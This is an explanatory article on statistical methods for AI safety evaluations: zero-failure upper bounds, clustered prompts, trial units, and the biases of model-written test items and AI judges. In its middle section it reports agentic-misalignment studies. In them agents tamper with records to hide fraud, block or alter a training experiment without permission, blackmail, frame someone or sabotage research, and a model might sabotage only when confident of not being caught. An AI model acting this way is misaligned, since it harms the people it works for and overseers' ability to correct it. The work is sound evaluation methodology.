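An evaluator can instead ask which failure rates would have made a clean result unlikely. If n prompts are independent and each has a probability p of failure, the probability that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 520 prompts, it gives 0.58%, and the exact formula gives 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 prompts.

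The 3 depends on the confidence level. When its sample contains no matches, *SignalCount* (2026), a system that estimates how many records match a description, uses a 90% bound, which replaces the 3 with 2.3. A two-sided 95% interval replaces the 3 with 3.7, so the upper end for 520 prompts would be 0.71%.

Kaur traces the rule to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* Doctors often have to judge the risk of a complication that none of their patients has had. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites later medical papers that recommend reporting an upper bound on the risk in such cases, and notes that engineers have the same problem with parts that have never failed.

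The exact method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, also works when there are a few failures. One failure in 520 prompts raises the upper bound from 0.57% to about 0.91%.

To plan a test, evaluators can solve the formula for the number of trials. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the number of trials without a failure needed to support a claim that the failure rate is below ε as ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε), rounded up. For a limit of 1%, that is 299 trials.

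Requiring zero failures is strict, though. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass all 299 trials only 22% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, a model would need a failure rate of about 0.075%. A test with about 630 prompts that allows up to two failures supports the same claim, and the model with a 0.5% failure rate would pass it about 39% of the time.

### Clean results from related prompts

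Suppose the 520 prompts come from 52 templates with ten variants each, and the model's true failure rate is 1%. If the prompts were independent, the probability that the model passes all of them would be 0.99⁵²⁰, or 0.5%. If the variants of each template always had the same outcome, there would be only 52 separate trials, and the probability would be 0.99⁵², or 59%.

A beta-binomial model, like the one that Luettgau and colleagues used for GAIA, covers the cases in between. It draws each template's failure rate from a Beta distribution with parameters

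α = p(1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1),

where p is the average failure rate and ρ is the intraclass correlation. The probability that all m variants of a template pass is

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + m − 1)/(α + β + m − 1).

With p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, α is 0.09 and β is 8.91. The first factor is 0.990, the probability that the first variant passes. The factors rise to 0.995 for the tenth variant, because each pass makes it more likely that the template is one the model handles well. Their product is 0.932, and raising this to the power of 52 gives a 2.6% probability of a clean result.

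A tempting shortcut is to put the effective sample size into the simple formula. The design effect is 1.9, so the 520 prompts have the precision of about 274 independent ones, and 0.99²⁷⁴ is 6.4%. This is more than twice the beta-binomial figure. The table compares the two methods for several values of ρ:

| ρ | Probability of a clean result at a 1% failure rate | Same, by the shortcut | Upper bound after a clean result | Same, by the shortcut |
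|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 6.4% | 0.82% | 1.09% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 39% | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 59% | 59% | 5.6% | 5.6% |

Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the right effective sample size when ρ is 0 or 1, but one that is too small in between. The design effect measures variance, and when failures are rare, much of the variance comes from the few templates that fail many times. The probability of a clean result depends only on how likely each template is to fail at least once. For calculating that probability, ten variants of a template with a ρ of 0.1 are equivalent to about seven independent prompts, while the design effect implies 5.3.

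The beta-binomial figure is also approximate, because different patterns of failure can give the same ρ. If about 9% of the templates fail 11% of the time and the rest never fail, the average rate is still 1% and ρ is 0.1, but the probability of a clean result is 3.4%. If almost all the templates fail 0.9% of the time and one in 1,000 always fails, the probability of a clean result is 0.9%. These are the highest and lowest probabilities possible for this average rate and ρ when each template has its own failure rate, so the shortcut's 6.4% is too high under any such pattern.

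Kaur recommends reporting the exact bound for independent prompts alongside a second bound that allows for clustering. Kaur suggests calculating the second bound with either a beta-binomial model or generalised estimating equations, a regression method that uses clustered standard errors. The regression method does not work when no failures are observed, for the same reason that Miller's formula does not.

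The evaluator can't estimate ρ for the beta-binomial model from a test with no failures, because every outcome is the same whether or not the variants are related. The evaluator has to take ρ from other data, such as the results of an earlier model that failed some of the same prompts, much as Qiu took ρ from a pilot. Without such data, the evaluator can treat each template as a single trial, which gives the bound of 5.6%. If the suite's clusters are unlabelled, even this method requires the evaluator to judge which prompts belong together.

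### How many prompts a claim needs

Kaur calculates how much a clean result should change someone's beliefs. The calculation compares two hypotheses, that the model fails at an elevated rate p or at an acceptable rate of half that. After n independent prompts with no failures, the odds of the elevated rate are multiplied by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

At 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 0.1%, this is 0.77, so someone who started with even odds would still put the probability of the elevated rate at about 43%. The number of prompts required rises in proportion as failures become rarer:

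| What a clean result achieves | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of the elevated rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Would occur less than 5% of the time at the elevated rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cuts the odds by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts the odds by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

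The last row would suit a regulator who starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a release unnecessarily. Kaur assumes that a developer could feasibly run at most 100,000 prompts. If so, no benchmark could meet any of these standards for a failure rate of 0.001%, and developers would need other kinds of evidence.

These numbers depend heavily on which failure rate counts as acceptable. In the table, 138 prompts without a failure halve the odds that the failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5%. If the alternative were a rate of zero, 69 prompts would be enough.

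Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts and hypothesised failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result multiplies the odds of the lower rate by about 14, and a single failure multiplies them by about 7. Both results favour the lower rate because even one failure is fewer than the average of 5.2 or 2.6 that the two rates predict. At rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a single failure favours the higher rate and is stronger evidence than a clean result.

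For the most serious harms, the failure rate may matter less than whether the model can produce the harmful output at all. A failure that others can reproduce shows that it can, as Kaur points out, while finding no failures is only weak evidence that it can't.

Kaur audited eight evaluation suites to see whether they are large enough to support such claims. If the true failure rate is 1%, seven of the eight have the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of observing no failures below 5%. If the rate is 0.1%, none has the 2,995 prompts needed. At that rate, the largest suite, with 2,100 prompts, would show no failures 12% of the time, and AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would show none 59% of the time.

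The suites are much worse at showing that one model is safer than another. The largest suite has a 59% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, and AdvBench has a 23% chance. Kaur calculates that raising this probability, called *power*, to 80% requires about 3,679 prompts per model.

This comparison treats the two models' results as independent, although evaluators usually give both models the same prompts. If the safer model failed only on prompts that the other model also failed, a paired comparison would need roughly a third as many prompts.

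Kaur took only the number of prompts from each suite. She or he assumed the same failure rates for every suite, based on published estimates. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 safe prompts, for example, test whether models refuse harmless requests. The audit therefore checks sample sizes and doesn't show how often any model fails.

The audit also assumes that prompts are independent. If every ten prompts shared a template, with a correlation (ρ) of 0.1 between prompts from the same template, the number required would rise from 299 to 430. HarmBench, which has 400 prompts, would then no longer have enough to meet the standard.

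An upper bound on the failure rate applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The queries came mostly from ordinary use, so a bound from either benchmark can't be read as a failure rate for ordinary users. The comparison doesn't show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks.

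### What counts as one trial

All these calculations require deciding what counts as a trial. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) proposes a protocol for AI evaluation. Its evaluator, for example, had no false alarms on 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Counting components separately under different conditions gives 54 results with no false alarms and lowers the bound to 5.4%. The paper bases its safety claim on the 20 components and reports the 54 results only as a description.

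Kaur recommends that every report of a clean result state the trial unit, the number of trials, the number of responses per prompt and ρ. The trial unit is especially easy to get wrong when the attackers are human. If an expert sends a model 100 prompts and adapts each one to the previous response, Kaur counts the campaign as one trial. A second trial would have to start again, either with another expert or without any information from the first attempt.

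One attack campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of prompts. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If unsafe models gave unsafe responses to 0.1% of prompts from a fixed set and safe models to 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 clean results to reduce the odds that much. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85% of safe models, its failure reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Evaluators can estimate the success rate against unsafe models by attacking a model they know to be unsafe, but Kaur finds that developers almost never report this rate.

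Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 describes the model's testing. According to Kaur, the model gave a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Treating each prompt, rather than each response, as a trial gives a failure rate of 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, though it reports that one of the four flagged prompts disrupted the model in about half of its responses. If a single harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, between about 5 and 18 responses were harmful, or 0.3% to 1.1% of the total. Dividing the four flagged prompts by the 1,640 responses would give 0.24%, which is neither the share of prompts that were flagged nor the share of responses that were harmful.

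Kaur considers the per-response rate more relevant to deployment, because users receive responses. The per-prompt rate is closer to the risk from someone who keeps asking, but it depends on how many times the evaluator ran each prompt.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how much responses to the same prompt vary. It collected 20 responses to each prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, using different random seeds and temperatures. A single response agreed with the majority of the 20 for only 92.5% of prompts. The paper recommends at least three responses per prompt, which raises agreement to 95%. But agreement with the majority is a poor standard for rare failures, because a prompt that produces two harmful responses in 20 counts as safe.

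Recent reports leave some of these questions open. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of prompts, with a margin of 0.73 points. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 96.34% and 0.16 points.

The section on these tests doesn't give the number of prompts or the number of responses to each. If the margins are 95% intervals for independent trials, they imply about 3,600 trials for the new model and 53,000 for Claude Opus 5. The difference may arise because the models answered the same prompts a different number of times. The margins would then have been calculated as if related responses were independent. If the same requests appear in all seven languages, the translations are also related.

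The same section reports that the new model refused 0% of harmless requests, with no margin of error. An upper bound would be more informative. It would be 0.3% if there were 1,000 independent prompts and 0.03% if there were 10,000.

A published 0% may include some failures, since 0.4% also rounds to zero. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results from several developers and found that what counted as a trial differed among them. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, while for one result Anthropic counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. The paper chose documents because they contained such results, so it doesn't show how common it is to report them.

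### A few scenarios run many times

Tests of how AI agents behave often use a small number of detailed scenarios. Anthropic's system card, for example, includes 16 scenarios about influence operations, with ten conversations for each. If a model behaved well in all 160 conversations, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 1.9% if each conversation counts as a trial and 17% if each scenario does.

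*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) studied individual scenarios in more depth. In one, an AI agent works on the laptop of a man who is closing his start-up. He has paid himself $35,000 of the company's money and asks the agent to help hide this from investors. Another AI model plays the man and simulates the computer. Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 13 models and counted the runs in which the agent tampered with company records.

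DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, Claude Opus 4.8 in one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. The Wilson interval, which Lynch and colleagues used, runs from 0% to 16% for a model that never tampered in 20 runs and from about 1% to 24% for a model that tampered once. The runs clearly show that DeepSeek V4 tampers more often than the other three models in this scenario, but they don't show that Claude Sonnet 4.6 is safer than Claude Opus 4.8, even in this scenario.

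The intervals describe how much the rate might change with another 20 runs of the same scenario. For that purpose, it is reasonable to treat the runs as independent, because each one starts afresh. But if the aim is to estimate how often a model would help conceal fraud in general, all 20 runs belong to one cluster. Like tasks from a single software repository, they can't show how much results vary between clusters.

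In another of their scenarios, an AI agent at an AI company learns that the company is about to run a training experiment that the agent has objected to. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no failures in the fraud scenario, blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 11 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time. The two scenarios test different kinds of misbehaviour, so the results don't conflict, but the first result didn't indicate that the second was likely.

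Ten of the 12 models in this scenario showed no covert sabotage, for a total of 200 clean runs. Applying the rule of three to those runs gives a misleadingly low upper bound of 1.5%, because the ten models were grouped together only for having no covert sabotage. Across all 12 models, the rate was 12 in 240, or 5%. For any one of the ten, the 95% upper bound is 13.9%.

An evaluator who wants to generalise should use more scenarios, even if this means fewer runs of each. Suppose an evaluator can afford 500 runs, and ρ between runs of the same scenario is 0.5. The beta-binomial model gives:

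| Scenarios × runs per scenario | Probability of a clean result at a 1% average failure rate | Upper bound after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 100 | 77% | 11% |
| 20 × 25 | 47% | 3.9% |
| 100 × 5 | 10% | 1.3% |
| 500 × 1 | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Even these bounds assume that the scenarios are a random sample of the situations that matter. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would make models misbehave and refined those scenarios by testing particular models, so the resulting rates are probably too high for typical situations. A model may also have a low rate only because nobody adapted the scenario to its weaknesses, so Lynch and colleagues warn against using the rates to rank models.

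Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research and found no confirmed cases. They built their scenarios more systematically, by combining a purpose for the research, a type of task, whether the research threatened to change the model itself, and whether the model worked alone. These combinations cover more situations than a single scenario does, but they overlap. For example, five purposes and four types of task would make 20 scenarios, with each purpose appearing four times. No failures in all 20 would give an upper bound on the failure rate of 13.9% if the scenarios are independent, but 45% if only the purpose affects the outcome.

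One run in these tests can have several branches, because the AI model that conducts the test can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try again. It often does this because the tested model refused or suspected that it was being tested. Souly and colleagues report some outcomes in three ways, using the last branch, any branch or the average over branches. The branches aren't independent trials, because they share an opening and the later ones respond to what happened before.

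Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it would not be caught, or in response to a trigger that their scenarios lacked. More runs of the same scenarios would not reveal this, because the trigger would be missing every time.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that good results on a few scenarios may not carry over to others. Its test had three scenarios, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The best version of training on many similar scenarios reduced the rate of misbehaviour on this test from 22% to about 1% in an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, but training of this kind did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader audit.

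The same pattern appeared in released models. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios, and its blackmail rate was near zero. Claude Opus 4.5 had no such training and scored 0% on the three-scenario test. But in situations far from the training scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5.

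## Test items written and scored by AI models

Writing scenarios by hand is slow, so evaluators often have language models write them. Perez and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, which re-examines some of their questions, estimates that 45% of the AI safety benchmarks in one database contain model-written items.

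The re-examined set has about 24,500 multiple-choice questions on 16 topics, such as a desire for power or wealth. People wrote about a third of them, and an early Anthropic model wrote the rest:

1. The researchers described a tendency and gave the model some example questions, from a set of 160 that they had written.
2. The model wrote one question per request, at a temperature of 1.4, which makes output more random than usual.
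3. In a separate request, a model decided which answer showed the tendency.
4. Crowd workers spot-checked the results.

Despite these checks, some questions appeared more than ten times, some answer choices contained hints about which one to pick, and the answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking were entirely inverted.

The set has human-written and model-written questions on the same topics, so it also shows how much results depend on the writer. GPT-3.5's results differed by an average of 14 percentage points between the two kinds of question, and Claude 3 Haiku's by 23. With about 1,500 independent questions per topic, the standard error of this difference from sampling alone would be at most about 3 points.

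In the most extreme case, Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer on 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. But this comparison may not have corrected the inverted answer key. If it didn't, and the key was wrong for only the model-written questions, the 88% should be 12%.

The human-written questions are not necessarily better. A language model that graded all the questions for quality gave the human-written ones an average of 7.2 out of 10 and the model-written ones 8.1. When a newer model wrote the questions, the gap in results shrank to 2 or 3 points, but only if its prompts included topics from the human-written questions. Much of the original gap may have come from the choice of topics.

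### One writer, one cluster

If one model writes all the templates in a suite, the whole suite is a single cluster. Even items from different templates depend on which situations that model uses to reveal a tendency, how tempting it makes the bad option and which answer it counts as bad. For example, if the model that writes the items (the *generator*) always makes the bad option obvious, the tested model will look safer on every template.

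The formula for reading passages can include this, with templates in place of passages:

variance of the mean = G/g + B/k + W/n + A/(nK).

G is the variance between generators and g is the number of generators. As before, B, W and A are the variances due to templates, items and answers. With one generator, the first term equals G, no matter how large the suite is.

Suppose the standard deviation between generators is 5 points, and B, W and A are 1/24, 1/24 and 1/6, as in the example with passages. One generator writes 1,000 items from 100 templates, and the model answers each item once. The standard error is 2.5 points without the generator term and 5.6 points with it. Using ten times as many templates and items reduces these figures to 0.8 and 5.1 points.

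In this example, items from different templates have a correlation of only 0.01, but even that limits the effective sample size to about 1/ρ = 100.

An evaluator can't detect the slant from the spread of results. A slant that adds 5 points to every item also adds 5 points to the suite's average, so each item's deviation from that average, which clustered standard errors are calculated from, stays the same. The slant is harmless only if the evaluator wants to measure the score on items that this generator would write.

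Measuring repetition doesn't reveal it either. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle private information, has 160 model-written scenarios. Its developers converted the scenarios to embeddings and measured the similarity of all 12,720 pairs, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average was 0.42 overall, 0.66 within a sector and 0.39 across sectors. They took this as evidence of broad coverage and little redundancy. But a scenario about a bank and one about a hospital can be worded quite differently and still both make it obvious which information is private.

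*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that automates the whole process. A model writes scenarios for a behaviour the researcher specifies, simulates the user and any software tools, and scores the resulting conversations. For their published comparison of 16 models, Gupta and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.1 for every stage. They generated three suites of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, and their error bars show the standard deviation across the three suites.

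New suites can contain new scenarios, so these error bars capture more variation than repeated runs of fixed questions would. But Claude Opus 4.1 wrote all three suites, so the error bars don't account for its bias. The scenarios it wrote form one cluster, and the tool can also produce groups within that cluster that share a template. At one setting, a suite of 50 scenarios consists of ten base scenarios with five versions of each.

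### What other generators reveal

An evaluator can use a second generator to see whether the model that writes the items affects the score, and a third to begin estimating how much scores vary between generators.

Suppose three generators each write a suite for the same behaviour, and a model's failure rates are 20%, 24% and 31%, each with a clustered standard error of 2.5 points. The first suite alone gives a 95% interval of about 15% to 25%, and the third alone gives 26% to 36%, so each interval excludes the other suite's result. Treating the generators as three clusters gives an average of 25% with a standard error of 3.2 points. With so few clusters, the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 39%. This interval is not very informative, but it accounts for the variation between generators, which the narrower intervals leave out.

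Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, made a small comparison of this kind. They took 351 dilemmas from a safety benchmark and had Gemini 3 Flash add an update to each that makes the usually safe action harmful. For example, if a process is encrypting a company's files, waiting becomes more dangerous than intervening. They then measured how often models that had chosen the safe action stuck with it after the update. For 51 of the dilemmas, they repeated the test with updates by GPT-5.4 mini:

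| Model tested | Failure rate, Gemini 3 Flash's updates | Failure rate, GPT-5.4 mini's updates | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 50.0% | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 25.0% | +2.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 17.8% | 24.4% | +6.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.6% | 26.7% | +11.1 |

The average change was 4.4 points, but the sample is too small to tell whether the generators really differ. Each rate is based on 44 or 45 dilemmas, so even the largest change is a net increase of only five failures. A paired test on that change could not give a P-value below 0.06.

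Claude Sonnet 4.6 had by far the highest failure rate with both generators. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate with updates written by a model from its own family and the second-highest with GPT-5.4 mini's. The three lower rates were very close when GPT-5.4 mini wrote the updates, but Choi and Kwon think Gemini 3.1 Pro's original result may be slightly too favourable.

The evidence is stronger that models do better on ability tests they wrote themselves. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests and then take all of them. They compared each model's score with the group average, and checked whether the model did better by this measure on its own test than on a human-written benchmark. On their own tests, models gained an average of about 10% of the group's average score in mathematics and 6% in language understanding.

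Most of this advantage came from wrong answer keys, because a model that makes a mistake in the key tends to repeat it on the test. Combining generators and having them check each other's keys raised the correlation with human-written benchmarks from 0.66 to 0.83. Safety tests often have no answer key, but a generator could make a similar error by misjudging which action is harmful.

A slant that affects all models equally cancels out when an evaluator compares them. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge conversations, replaced GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 as the generator of those conversations. The ranking of the 19 judges that had not written any conversations barely changed. This result is reassuring about rankings but provides little evidence about absolute rates, because a generator could make every model look safer without changing their order.

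The choice of generator can also affect how well a test works. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write political questions, GPT-5's were mostly neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model. In another experiment, they instructed a model to become increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. On a 10-point scale for this behaviour, the instructed model scored only about 1 point higher than a model without the instruction when GPT-5 played the user, but about 6 points higher when other models did.

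### When generators think alike

Averaging over generators works best if their biases are independent, but *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) casts doubt on that independence. For each open-ended request, it collected 50 responses from each of 25 models. The 50 most similar of these responses came from about eight models on average. They would all have come from one model if each model had its own style and ideas.

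*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the original study overstated this. The original study treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but the 2026 paper found that 20% to 32% of pairs of responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 even when the two responses expressed different ideas. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remained. In the 2026 paper's own test, 15 models wrote 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river.

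If a pair of generators' slants has correlation r, the first term of the variance formula becomes

(G/g) × [1 + (g − 1)r].

This is the design effect again, with generators as the observations. The differences between generators reflect only G(1 − r), because the shared part of the slant moves all their averages together. Suppose the slants have a standard deviation of 5 points and r is 0.5. The averages of three generators would typically have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, which suggests a standard error of 2.0 for their mean, but the true standard error is 4.1. Adding generators could never reduce it below 3.5, so including some human-written items would be useful. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt made responses more varied, so an evaluator may be able to reduce the overlap that way.

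### Judges that make the same mistakes

Language models also score many safety tests, and their scores depend on how the evaluator words the instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one Claude Sonnet model 12 versions of its scoring instructions. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the Claude model judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Across the six models tested, the gap between each model's highest and lowest rates averaged 13.4 percentage points. The typical effect of wording is smaller than that gap. If the effects are normally distributed, a 13.4-point range across 12 wordings implies a standard deviation of about 4 points.

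Asking the same judge again adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* found that ten ratings from the same judge were worth fewer than two independent ones on its main set of answers. Treating the ten ratings as independent made the standard error about 2.7 times too small at the median, which corresponds to a design effect of about 7.3 and a ρ of about 0.7.

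The repeated ratings can also make a judge look more accurate than it is, because a judge that keeps making the same mistake looks consistent. Some statistical models estimate error rates from how often ratings agree, without knowing the right answers. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* tested a standard one that assumes independent ratings, using 42 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset. In all 42, the statistical model underestimated the sum of the judge's two error rates (for accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones), with a median shortfall of 31 percentage points. Allowing for the correlation between ratings reduced the median error to 13 points.

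Evaluators can use several different judges instead, but these often make the same mistakes too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The 1,000 items each had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the most common label. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine were worth

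9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent votes. By the same formula, five judges are worth 1.95, and no number of similar judges can be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli estimated that a majority vote of nine judges with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have been right on about 94% of items.

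Using judges from different developers barely helped, because their errors were almost as correlated as those of judges from the same developer. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated and lowered the panel's value to 1.94 votes.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth more, but still only 2.67 votes. Kohli found a similar value, 1.99, when the judges chose the better of two chatbot responses. Neither task is safety scoring, where the correlation could be higher or lower.

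### Items and judges as crossed clusters

Scores from a panel of judges are crossed, because each score belongs to both an item and a judge, whereas reading questions are nested within passages. If judges A and B both score items 1 and 2, A's two scores share A's strictness, and the two scores for item 1 share whatever makes that item hard to judge.

Scores from a panel of judges overlap by item and judge, just as author entries overlap by paper and author. A judging panel therefore resembles co-authorship more closely than nested templates do. However, researchers choose their co-authors, while an evaluator can have every judge score every item, which makes it much easier to separate the effects of items and judges.

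Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a variance formula for crossed designs of this kind. It covers items, judges, prompt wording, temperature and repeated runs, but not generators, which can be added in the same way. For one answer per item and fixed scoring instructions, a simplified version is

variance of the mean = G/g + B/k + (W + A)/n + J/q + D/(nq),

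where q is the number of judges, J is the variance in their overall strictness, and D is the variance in their disagreements about particular items. More items reduce the effect of D but not of J.

Suppose judges' strictness has a standard deviation of 4 points, about the same as the effect of wording above. With the earlier values for the other terms, D small enough to ignore, and independent generators and judges, the standard error in percentage points is:

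| Generators | Judges | 1,000 items from 100 templates | 10,000 items from 1,000 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 3.8 |

A standard error clustered only by template would be about 2.5 points in the third column and 0.8 in the last, regardless of the number of generators and judges. Using three generators and three judges with 1,000 items gives a more precise result than using one generator and one judge with 10,000.

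Messing measured several of these effects on 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judges scored 141 responses from four models. Differences in the judges' strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, their disagreements about particular items for 16.7%, and differences in how the instructions' wording affected their scores for 12.4%. Differences between items accounted for 20.8%. Three judges are too few to measure variation in strictness precisely, but the share due to the judges stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one of them.

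Wording had almost no effect of its own in this analysis, although it made a large difference to the Claude Sonnet judge. This may be because a change in wording makes some judges stricter and others more lenient, so the effects mostly cancel in an average over judges. They can't cancel this way in an evaluation that uses only one judge.

In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, naive standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included all the measured sources of error, so the correct figures were about two to three times as large. (Messing's April 2026 abstract gave a range of 40% to 60%.) Messing's intervals allow for other judges, so they are too wide for an evaluator who wants to know only how these three judges would score the model.

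Collecting more data with the same judge can make a confidence interval less reliable, because the interval narrows around that judge's scores. Messing simulated samples of human comparisons between chatbots, scored by a single judge with one set of instructions. The naive 95% interval had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 it contained the average for the full set of judges and instructions only 78% of the time.

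On the safety benchmark, using three judges and three versions of the instructions would cut the standard error by 49% for nine times the cost. Using five versions and eight repeated runs would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. These projections assume that the judges' biases are independent. If the biases are correlated, as the errors of Kohli's judges were, adding judges would help less.

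*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) distinguishes between the advantage a model gets from writing a test and the advantage it gets from scoring one, and notes that the two may compound when the same model does both. Using the same model for both tasks can also affect other models' scores. For example, a model that overlooks subtle kinds of deception will write few scenarios about them and may miss them when it scores the responses.

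The variance then includes twice the covariance between the generator's slant and the judge's strictness. If these have standard deviations of 5 and 4 points, their combined standard deviation is 6.4 points when they are independent and 7.8 points when their correlation is 0.5. Gupta and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1's scores correlated at 0.86 with human scores on 40 conversations, which is good evidence that it ranks conversations sensibly. But a judge can rank conversations correctly and still be too strict or too lenient with all of them, and this check can't show which scenarios the generator left out.

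To check whether a model's errors in writing items are related to its errors in scoring them, an evaluator can have three models each write a third of the items and score all of them. The errors are related if each model finds more failures in its own items than the other two models do, after adjusting for how strict it is on items it didn't write.
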